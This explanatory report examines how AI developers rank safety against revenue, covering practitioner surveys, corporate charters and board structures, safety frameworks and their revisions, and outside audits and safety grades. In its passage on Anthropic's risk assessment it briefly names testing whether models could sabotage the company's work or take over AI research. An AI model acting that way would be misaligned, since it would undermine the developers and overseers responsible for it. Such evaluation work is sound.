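Four of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed compared how practitioners ranked responsible AI concerns, and they report that privacy came first in all four. They attribute this to privacy law. In studies from before 2023, practitioners often raised privacy as their main concern because of European and Californian rules, while many had never considered fairness relevant to their work. European practitioners, who have worked under strict privacy rules for years, also tend to be more aware of responsible AI in general.

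The explanation is plausible, and it fits the experiment in which reading about AI regulation led US managers to value safety more. But practitioners may also value privacy for the same reasons as everyone else. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, one of the four surveys, more than 60% of a representative US sample placed privacy among the five most important values for AI systems.

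Results on fairness and transparency differed across the four surveys. Practitioners ranked both fairly high in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but below concerns such as reliability, safety and accountability in the 2024 and 2025 surveys. Deng and colleagues think the surveys' different samples and settings are a more likely explanation than a decline in practitioners' concern for fairness.

The 2022 survey shows how much people's answers depend on the form of the question. It compared 140 US practitioners with 516 members of the public, after excluding people who failed attention checks. Each person chose the five most important values from a list of 12. Seventy-six percent of the public chose safety. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often.

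Participants also rated the importance of values in particular systems, and practitioners gave lower ratings than the public to privacy, safety, accountability, transparency and even fairness. The two results are compatible because choosing five values, like dividing a fixed number of points, shows only their relative importance. When fairness conflicted with privacy, both practitioners and the public favoured privacy, so even the order of those two values depends on how researchers ask about them.

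Demographics and politics explain part of the gap. Women and Black respondents tended to rate most of the values higher and were fewer among the practitioners, which explains about 15% of the difference in overall ratings. Practitioners were also twice as likely to describe themselves as liberal (52% against 26%), which explains about 27% of the difference in views of fairness. Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, and the rest came from mailing lists at one large technology company, so they may not be typical of AI staff.

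The survey is evidence that developers' staff may want different things from AI than the public does, but it doesn't show how much revenue either group would give up to get them.

### Staff who see nothing to weigh

A company can neglect a danger without ever weighing it against profit. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation in 2023. They also interviewed three data scientists and two people from the organisation's governance team, which promoted responsible AI.

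The governance team had prepared templates and training and was coaching its colleagues, but responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings the team attended. Staff treated it as a low risk compared with missing a client's deadline. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation required it. Another team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied. Asked about possible concerns, a data scientist immediately told the researchers that the project had none.

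Nahar and colleagues suspect that news stories have led staff to think of responsible AI as a matter of race and gender, and therefore to see no problem in projects that involve neither. To test whether better examples would help, they ran an experiment with 29 practitioners. They advertised it as a study of how people evaluate machine-learning models, because people who don't care about responsible AI rarely volunteer for research on it.

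Each participant looked for possible harms from one of their own projects, first without help and then with two short stories, written by a language model, about how the project might hurt someone. Some participants got ordinary stories, and others got stories designed to be surprising, concrete and severe. In one of the latter, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a lift because only one disabled employee uses it.

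| Stories in the second task | Minutes spent, first task | Minutes spent, second task | Harms found, first task | Harms found, second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 8.3 | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Surprising and severe | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.31 | 2.31 |

Practice can't explain the difference, since both groups had already done one task. The result suggests that some of the staff's indifference came from failing to imagine the harm, rather than from deciding that deadlines matter more. If so, a skipped test doesn't always reveal a company's priorities. But the participants had already set aside time for the study, so they didn't have to miss a deadline or tell a client that the product would be late.

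### Researchers at frontier developers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven researchers at frontier companies and four who had left one. They asked whether companies would release a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research or keep it for their own use, a question much closer to a frontier developer's deployment decision.

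Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the model internal and a fifth expected a public release. The rest gave mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company. Field and colleagues also counted how many interviews mentioned each reason.

| Expected decision | Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Keep internal | Avoid helping competitors | 12 |
| Keep internal | Save scarce computing power for the company's own research | 10 |
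| Keep internal | Security, including stopping others from copying the model's abilities | 6 |
| Release | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Release | Government intervention | 7 |

Economic reasons were the most common both for selling access to such a model and for withholding it. Selling access brings in revenue that a company can show to investors, but it also helps rivals and uses up computing power. One former frontier researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. A company may therefore withhold such a model as much for profit as out of caution.

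The security reason is also ambiguous. Some participants may have worried about how irresponsible people would use the model, but a company also has a commercial motive to stop rivals from training their own models on its model's answers.

These are predictions about future models, and judging by their listed roles, more than half of the participants had never worked at a frontier company. The counts also show only how many participants mentioned a reason, not how much it would influence a decision. An executive who hears ten arguments about competition and one about security might still decide based on security.

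### What staff can see and who speaks up

Staff are well placed to report the pressures they work under. An engineer knows whether a manager cut a month of testing to a week, but may not know whether the manager was worried about revenue or thought the first week's results were good enough. Few of the people in these studies take part in the final decision. Only four of Wang and colleagues' 16 participants were managers or executives, and all 11 current and former frontier staff in Field and colleagues' study were research scientists.

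Survey and interview results also depend on who agrees to take part. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, argue that developers who object to unethical work risk losing their jobs, so many will keep quiet even when speaking up would be better for society. They did not measure this, but they say developers have often approached them at conferences to ask whether to take that risk.

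The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports employees who raise concerns, identified 16 cases in which insiders anonymously took AI safety concerns to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026).

Either tendency can badly distort a survey. Suppose 200 of a developer's 1,000 employees think it puts revenue ahead of safety, and 10% of the other 800 respond to a survey. If critics are twice as likely to respond, 40 of the 120 replies will be critical, or 33%. If critics are afraid and only half as likely to respond, 10 of the 90 replies will be critical, or 11%. The true figure is 20% in both cases, and a researcher who sees only the replies can't tell whether the survey result is too high or too low.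 Interview studies have the same problem. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 157 didn't take part.

AIWI is running an anonymous survey, developed with Coventry University, of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anonymity should make critics less afraid to respond. The survey asks what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, and how their companies evaluate concerns. Respondents don't have to name their employer, but some questions are meant to be easy for insiders and hard for impostors. AIWI plans to publish a report but says it won't compare companies, so the results may show how often staff hold back concerns without showing which companies give them reason to.

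## Priority rules in charters, company law and safety frameworks

Developers have adopted charters, contracts and safety frameworks with rules that put safety first. A safety framework is a published set of rules on which risks a developer tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. An engineer who wants to delay a launch may be able to cite these documents, but how far a rule limits a company depends on its wording, who can change it and who can enforce it.

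### What five developers put first

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised to stop competing with any careful, like-minded project that came close to building such AI first, and to help it instead.

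Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The 2021 statement of purpose, which Willison (2026) quotes, was about humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Both give directors little guidance on specific decisions, such as how long to test a model.

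Google DeepMind, whose mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. Google's 2018 AI principles listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons. In February 2025 Google dropped the list but kept a commitment to develop AI whose likely benefits substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks. A use that the old principles ruled out can now go ahead if Google judges that it meets this test.

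Meta is also an ordinary corporation. In its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, it promised not to release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack until it had reduced the risk. It also promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" such an attack if it couldn't make the model safe enough.

Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, gave up that status in 2024 and became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Its August 2025 safety framework set unusually precise limits for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous questions in xAI's tests and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. The honesty limit was still lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed.

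### What directors must and may do

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must be loyal to the company and its stockholders and take reasonable care. They may not knowingly break the law, even when it would be profitable. Within the law, they are supposed to pursue stockholders' value. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled that the directors of Craigslist, a classified-ads company, could not defend a policy that deliberately chose not to maximise that value in order to benefit its community of users.

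In practice, these directors have a lot of freedom. Under the "business judgement rule", courts won't second-guess a decision if the directors were informed, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in it. Directors of Alphabet could therefore hold back a model for a year if they believed that an accident would cost the company more than the delay. They would face legal trouble mainly if they admitted that the delay was bad for stockholders and that this didn't matter to them.

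Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. They may therefore accept a loss to protect strangers without arguing that caution will be profitable in the end. But Delaware's statute has no rule for weighing the three. A balancing decision is lawful if the directors were informed and disinterested, and if at least some people of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it.

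This rules out little, as the earlier example of three release options shows. With the other weights fixed, a director who gives economic reasons a weight of 7 will release the model now, one who gives them 4 will stage the release, and one who gives them 2 will withhold it. All three have balanced the interests, and a court would probably accept any of their decisions.

The statute lets only stockholders sue over the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected for Anthropic before its share sale, 2% would be $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies. Many investment funds could meet it, but they may have little interest in suing a company for favoring profit. Anyone injured by a product can still sue for that injury.

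### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. It later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. Under the final version, which Fortune (2025) reported that October, the business became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit kept control. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). It also appoints all the company's directors through a special class of shares.

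The attorneys general of Delaware and California could set conditions for OpenAI because they supervise charities. California's conditions are in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI. It requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security.

This goes well beyond an ordinary public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests. In the example of three release options, the staged release scores highest when the economic weight is 4. If the weight is zero, withholding the model scores highest with 54 points, compared with 43 for the staged release and 25 for releasing now.

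However, directors can still use the mission to justify counting commercial reasons. They might argue that withholding a model would deprive people of its benefits and leave OpenAI without enough money to pursue its mission. If they cut the ethical score for withholding from 8 to 2 for those reasons, its total falls to 42 and the staged release again has the highest total. They could also treat the launch date as a commercial question, which the rule doesn't cover.

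The agreement also protects the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which has a right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

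The committee is less independent than this suggests, because most of the nonprofit's directors may also be directors of the company. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit must have, within a year, at least two directors, including Kolter, who serve only on its board. Any director who sits on both boards owes duties to the nonprofit in one role and to the company in the other.

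Critics of the restructuring disagreed about how much the conditions achieved. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to it, called the mission-only rule and the committee's powers "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

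The board did once use its power over management, when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but it reinstated him within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. This supports a weaker version of Weissman's claim, which is that a board with full legal authority can still be unable to use it against a chief executive whom staff and investors support.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

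Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company, rather than put a charity in control. The trust holds a special share that it can't sell and that pays nothing. The share lets it elect a majority of Anthropic's board, so in principle it can replace a board that puts revenue ahead of safety.

The founders also have a great deal of power because they share control of a single share that carries 50.1% of the ordinary stockholder vote. That is enough to choose the directors whom the trust doesn't elect. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes the arrangement for a board of seven. The trust alone elects three directors, and stockholders, in effect the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent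 of a board committee that the founders are likely to control.

In a dispute between the trust and the founders, each side would therefore have chosen three directors, and someone both had accepted would cast the deciding vote. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and describes the trust as a good governance body, "not an AI safety body".

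Ordinary investors can't force Anthropic to put profit first, because they can't outvote the founders. The same arrangement would also protect founders who wanted to put profit ahead of safety. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so they would gain less personally from a higher share price, though they may still want more to give away.

The company's structure is meant to outlast its founders. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, their voting share will disappear once most of them have left, and directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. Under those provisions, they would have the statute's duty to balance competing interests and the discretion it allows.

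### What Anthropic tells investors

On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it must balance their financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The prospectus contains no promise to put the mission before returns. In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Anthropic warns investors, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose."

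Nearly a third of Anthropic's IPO filing is about risks. The company warns that AI could be catastrophic for humanity and that its new models may arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These warnings are weak evidence of what the company values. A company that sells shares can be liable for misleading investors, and warning them of a danger protects it whether or not it intends to address the danger.

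On thezvi's reading, Anthropic tells investors in its filing that slowing the frontier has to happen across the industry, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. He thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. A month later, Anthropic did act alone, delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks. The filing may therefore understate how much the company will give up, but a delay of that length hardly tests whether it would accept falling behind.

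Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, has said the real test will come when the public benefit is costly, according to HeadTopics. The prospectus does not specify how large a loss investors should expect Anthropic to accept.

### Who decides on a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets out who assesses a model's risks and who approves its release. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the most worrying of those it uses internally. A release between reports doesn't require a new report, but if a new public model is significantly more capable than those whose main dangers Anthropic has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of that model too.

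Anthropic's specialists test the models and draft the Risk Report. They look at whether the models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, or could themselves sabotage the company's work or take over AI research. Colleagues then review the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and outside experts usually comment too, but the reviewers can only advise.

Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with any deployment that depends on it. They must also explain why the benefits justify the risks. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

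The board and the trust usually see the report only after the two have approved it. The board and the trust must give their own approval if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers that other developers' models already create. In other cases, directors who objected would have to rely on their general authority over the company. The trust could replace directors, but that is a slow way to stop a launch.

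Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and leaves out information that an independent researcher would need to judge the risk. Its trust can also request a review of any report, and it approves the reviewers. The reviewers have 30 days to comment and may publish their criticism, but they can't block a release. Anthropic's board and trust can consider the report without waiting for their comments.

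Staff have some influence as well. At least 200 employees must receive the report in full, and any employee can report a breach of the policy anonymously. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a member of the board. These rules make a secret breach difficult, since many people would know what the report contained. They help staff less when a decision follows the procedure but staff think it is reckless.

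OpenAI's procedure differs from Anthropic's mainly at the last stage. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the leaders and stop the release. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, but the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't give it a similar veto.

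### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Some frameworks allow a developer to relax its safeguards if a competitor lacks similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. In February 2025 Google DeepMind had written that its decision to follow its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections.

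The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard does little good if an attacker can use another company's model. In a hypothetical case, a careless developer's release raises the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1% to 3%. A second developer's unprotected model would have added the same 2 percentage points if it had come first, but now it adds only 0.2, because most attackers already have what they need. If the second developer's limit is 1 percentage point of added risk, it can release its model without breaking its own rule.

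Each company's release makes the next one look harmless. A third developer could point to two unprotected models already released, and the first could argue that the others were about to release theirs anyway. Every company would then be following its own rules, even though the chance of an attack had more than tripled. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective would slow this process, but a company can be more protective than a rival with no safeguards and still be dangerous.

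Anthropic promises in its policy to delay in two situations, rather than listing conditions for relaxing its safeguards. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that could automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

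Neither promise applies if even one capable rival is careless, which is when a delay would harm Anthropic the most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations but doesn't commit to doing so. It also admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Because OpenAI and Google release models of similar capability, Anthropic will seldom be able to show that it is alone in the lead.

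Conditional promises can still be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's economic model, two companies can keep to a safe pace because each would respond if the other sped up. By the same logic, Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors gives them some assurance that they won't fall behind because of their caution. The assurance is weaker if developers can use new models in secret.

### Anthropic's 2026 revision

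The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, was much stricter. It matched levels of capability with required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced this unconditional promise. It now commits only to the measures it will take regardless of its competitors, and separates these from the measures it thinks the whole industry should take.

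Anthropic's main reason is that the total danger depends on what several developers do. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

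The economic models support only part of this reasoning. In Gan's simulated race, a lab that slowed down alone still made a catastrophe less likely, though it achieved far less than a common rule would have. Anthropic has to assume more, for example that its research or political influence protects people in ways that would disappear if it fell behind. This may be true, but any developer could claim the same.

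Anthropic also revised the policy because of its experience with the old version. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, summarises the company's review of that version, which was mixed. The review found that the policy had pushed Anthropic to build stronger safeguards and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. But it hadn't produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and governments had moved slowly. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision inside Anthropic, thought it had been a mistake to make such specific commitments in the first place.

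thezvi objects that people relied on those commitments. If a promise influences where people work and which laws they think are necessary, a company can't withdraw it without a cost to others, even for a good reason. He also fears that governments and rival developers will be less willing to trust any lab's promises, which would make a coordinated slowdown harder to arrange. He does give Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it broke the old rule.

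In Anthropic's defence, it had always described the policy as open to revision, and a company that follows a rule it no longer believes in may also do harm. But Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful rivals go ahead, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of a prediction about its competitors, before finding out what it would lose by keeping it.

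The new policy relies more on openness. Anthropic must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safeguards and report on whether it has met them. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and explains that the work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". One goal was to outperform all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, at getting around its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October 2026, almost three months early. A nonbinding goal can therefore motivate work, although Anthropic both set this goal and judged the result.

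In a follow-up post, thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", which rests on trust in Anthropic's judgement. He cites forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic doesn't follow its own recommendations for the industry, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in self-governance will largely have failed. Amodei is more hopeful about setting an example. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy responsible practices because these attract staff and customers. Amodei's view and his company's policy could both be right if rivals copy cheap precautions but not expensive pauses.

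Smaller revisions can matter too. In May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards to a model, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the dangers at that level came mostly from people tricking the model into helping them, rather than from theft. That may be correct, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

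Anthropic revised the policy four more times between February and July 2026. In April it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews, which strengthened oversight. In July it changed the threshold for automated AI research so that a model doesn't cross it merely by keeping progress from slowing down. The same update required at least 200 staff to see the full Risk Report, instead of everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic's reasons for these changes included the need to protect very sensitive information as the company grows.

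### Which rules would bind an unwilling company

The table sorts the rules by whether they set a strict order, weights or a floor for a company whose reasons conflict.

| Rule | Kind of ranking | Who could act against a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Duties in an ordinary Delaware corporation | Legal floor, then stockholders' value | Stockholders |
| Duties in a Delaware public benefit corporation | Legal floor, then weights that directors choose | Stockholders with enough shares |
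| OpenAI's mission-only rule on safety | Strict order, with financial interests excluded | The nonprofit's board and the attorneys general |
| OpenAI committee's power to halt a release | Floor that the committee sets case by case | The committee, the nonprofit's board and California's attorney general |
| OpenAI's clause on careless rivals | Floor that can fall | The committee |
| Google's 2025 AI principles | Weights | Alphabet's management and board |
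| Meta's and xAI's 2025 frameworks | Floors | Each company's management and board |
| Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause | Floor | Anthropic's board, until the company withdrew the promise |
| Anthropic's comparison of risks and benefits | Weights | Anthropic's board and the trust |
| Anthropic's promises about competitors | Floors that apply only in certain situations | Anthropic's board and the trust |

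A company that wanted to break its own safety framework could usually rewrite it first. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them. The board has to consult the trust but doesn't need its consent. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so if it weakened the framework, it would risk its reputation and might lose staff. State laws that require developers to follow their published frameworks add some legal force, but they don't prevent a company from publishing a weaker one.

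OpenAI's agreement with California is harder to escape, because neither side can end it without the other's written consent. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco. OpenAI's nonprofit must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission or let a new owner take control. If executives released a model that the committee had ordered them to hold back, that would clearly breach the agreement, and the attorney general could take the breach to court.

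The agreement constrains OpenAI much less if the nonprofit's board is also willing to take the risk. OpenAI must warn California before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the agreement has no provision on changes to the committee's membership. Unless Delaware objected, having required its own notice of significant governance changes, the board could replace cautious members with more permissive ones, who could then approve the release.

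The mission-only rule would be hard to enforce against directors who were careful about what they wrote down. If board minutes showed that OpenAI had ignored a safety warning to protect its revenue, the attorney general would have strong evidence of a breach. But if the directors had recorded that an early release would bring the benefits of AI to more people, a court would have to decide whether they believed it.

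## Scores of what companies publish and do

Few outsiders see a developer's board minutes, so researchers and advocacy groups try to infer its priorities from what it publishes. They count words in company documents, check pledges against public evidence, or ask experts to grade each company's safety practices. A few outside assessors have also seen internal material, and their reviews help show how reliable the public record is.

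### Counting words

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, studied the chatbot developers Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They searched technical reports from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek for 24 terms linked to responsible AI. xAI published nothing comparable until after the research ended. The terms and their variants made up 391 of the reports' about 97,900 words, or 0.4%.

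| Term | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 108 | 75 | 1 | 184 |
| Open | 9 | 10 | 34 | 53 |
| Alignment | 23 | 5 | 14 | 42 |
| Diverse | 2 | 7 | 9 | 18 |
| Fair | 8 | 5 | 1 | 14 |
| Privacy | 8 | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| Accountability | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Ethics | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Human rights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 24 terms | 201 | 125 | 65 | 391 |

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that companies focus more on mandated topics than on voluntary ones such as accountability and explainability. Their term counts support this only weakly. They don't say which terms they regard as mandated, and privacy, which many laws protect, appears less often than fairness or diversity. Safety appears most often in the table, but most of the safety work in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 was voluntary. The report predates the AI safety laws in California and New York.

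The words are also ambiguous. The count for "accountability" includes "account" and "accounted", and a report may use "diverse" to describe training data. DeepSeek looks worst in the table, but in September 2025 its researchers published a peer-reviewed paper explaining how they trained a reasoning model. Aaronson and Moreno credit the company for this openness, which a search for "transparent" would have missed.

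Aaronson and Moreno also asked the four chatbots how their developers had trained them to respect rights, fairness and democratic values. The answers were broad and similar. They are poor evidence about the companies, because a chatbot produces plausible text and may have little information about its developer's decisions. For example, all four described privacy protections, but Aaronson and Moreno cite reports that OpenAI and xAI had let search engines find users' conversations.

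*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) tracks OpenAI's vocabulary over almost ten years, using 424 articles from its website and 180 of its publications, up to July 2025. In 2024 the web articles used "safe" and its variants 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. Only 3.8% of the articles mentioned ethics, compared with 17.2% of the publications, so OpenAI's choice of words seems to depend partly on its audience. The few mentions in the articles were often trivial. One of the articles that used the word most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included it.

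Wilfley and colleagues see this as evidence of "ethics-washing", in which a company talks about responsibility without accepting limits on its actions. They argue that the language of safety favours technical staff and pushes aside questions of justice. The counts are decent evidence of which harms OpenAI prefers to discuss, but much weaker evidence of how it ranks ethics against profit. A company that checks whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon is meeting an ethical duty in Carroll's sense, even if it calls the work "safety".

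A word's count can also rise without OpenAI giving the subject more attention. The counts are yearly totals, so they go up if OpenAI publishes more. They also include technical uses of a word. "Policy" appeared 143 times in the 2017 web articles, mostly as a term for the rule an AI system uses to choose its next action.

### Auditing pledges

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft, labeling AI-generated images and sound, and reporting publicly on models' limitations. There were no penalties for breaking the commitments and no arrangements for checking whether companies kept them.

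*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Its evidence comes only from documents that the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024, not from leaks or press reports. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the pledges, because it is hard to say what counts as "empowering" a safety team.

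The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored worst on the commitment to protect model weights. It had three indicators, so the 16 companies could have earned 48 points in total. They earned eight, or 17%, and 11 companies earned none.

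One of the three indicators is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who tries to steal a model. Of the 16 companies, only Anthropic got the point. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public document, so a company with an undisclosed programme scores the same as a company with none.

A company may have a good reason not to describe its defences, because the details could help a thief. Wang, Huang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose something without weakening their security. This is a fair criticism of the other companies' openness, but it doesn't show whether their models are well protected.

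Points can also mislead. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no images or sound got the points automatically. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but this also promotes their products. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that undermined it. For example, Meta's work with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

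The total also depends on how the White House worded its pledges. Every indicator counts equally, and public reporting has seven indicators while weight security has three, so a company gains more points from full reporting than from securing its model weights. The audit does not measure what changed after the companies signed, so a company that was already testing its models in 2022 could earn the points for testing without doing anything new.

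### Grading safety practices

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has experts judge the evidence rather than use a checklist. For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, staff collected evidence on nine companies and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, from A+ (worth 4.3) to F (worth 0).

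| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D | F | No |
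| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | D- | F | No |

"Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. No company scored above a D+ for it, while the best grade for information sharing was a B+. Companies seem to find it easier to disclose risks than to show that they can handle the worst ones.

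The Index has no fixed weights for its indicators, so each expert decides which matter most within a domain. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Information sharing has ten indicators and governance has four, so a governance indicator counts, on average, two and a half times as much as an information-sharing one. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, which makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic's B for governance is due more to its Long-Term Benefit Trust or to its whistleblowing rules.

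The five companies that answered the institute's survey also have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more evidence to credit, and taking part is itself one of the 37 indicators. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition in which it stopped answering the survey. Not answering can't explain the whole fall, because the experts also found gaps in its testing and no procedure linking its risk thresholds to release decisions. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

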